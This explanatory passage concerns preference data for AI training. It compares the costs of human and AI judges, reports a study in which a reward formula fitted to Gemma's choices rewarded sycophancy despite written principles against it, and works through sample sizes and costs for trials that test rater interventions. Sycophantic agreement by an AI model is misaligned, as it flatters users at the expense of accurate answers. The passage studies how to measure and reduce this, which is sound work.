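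AI judges are the cheapest option for simple tasks. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hateful comments on TikTok, human labels cost $0.083 each, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. Comparing two long answers costs more, and the strongest models are much more expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates about $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, which is more than an ordinary human judgment in the table.

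Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the preference for agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used choices made by Gemma, a Google model, which was told to follow the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward formula fitted to Gemma's choices still rewarded it. Adding a penalty for sycophancy made the ratings depend less on whether the user had said they liked the material. So a written principle may be too weak when the developer only asks the judge which answer is better. If the judge also scores sycophancy separately, the developer can give that score a negative weight. The same approach could work with human raters, if they can recognise sycophancy well enough to score it.

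### How many judgments a trial would need

Before paying to slow down every rating, a developer could test whether it helps. Suppose the control group chooses the wrongly agreeing answer 55% of the time and the developer wants to detect a fall to 52%. The usual formula for the number of judgments in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.55 and p₂ is 0.52. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The trial therefore needs about 4,300 independent judgments per group. Detecting a fall to 50% would take about 1,600 per group, but detecting a fall to 54% would take about 39,000, so a small trial that finds no effect is only weak evidence against a modest one.

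At $15 an hour, a trial of a brief reminder with 4,300 judgments per group would cost roughly $2,100 in wages, and a trial comparing spoken reasoning with ordinary rating would cost about $7,000. Both are small compared with the cost of collecting a large preference dataset, although creating suitable pairs and checking the facts would add to them.

Each rater would make many judgments, so the judgments would not be fully independent. If every rater judged 100 pairs and the correlation between one rater's judgments was 0.02 (an invented but plausible figure), the developer would need about three times as many judgments, or 12,900 from 129 raters in each group. Having the same raters work both with and without the reminder could reduce that number, but the reminder's effect might carry over into the comparisons without it.

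Ordinary preference data would also be an inefficient source of test pairs. In the audit of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, only about 17% of pairs contained exactly one answer that wrongly agreed with the user. At that rate, a developer would have to collect about 25,000 judgments per group to get 4,300 useful ones, so writing pairs for the trial would be cheaper. The trial would also need a similar number of pairs in which the user is right.
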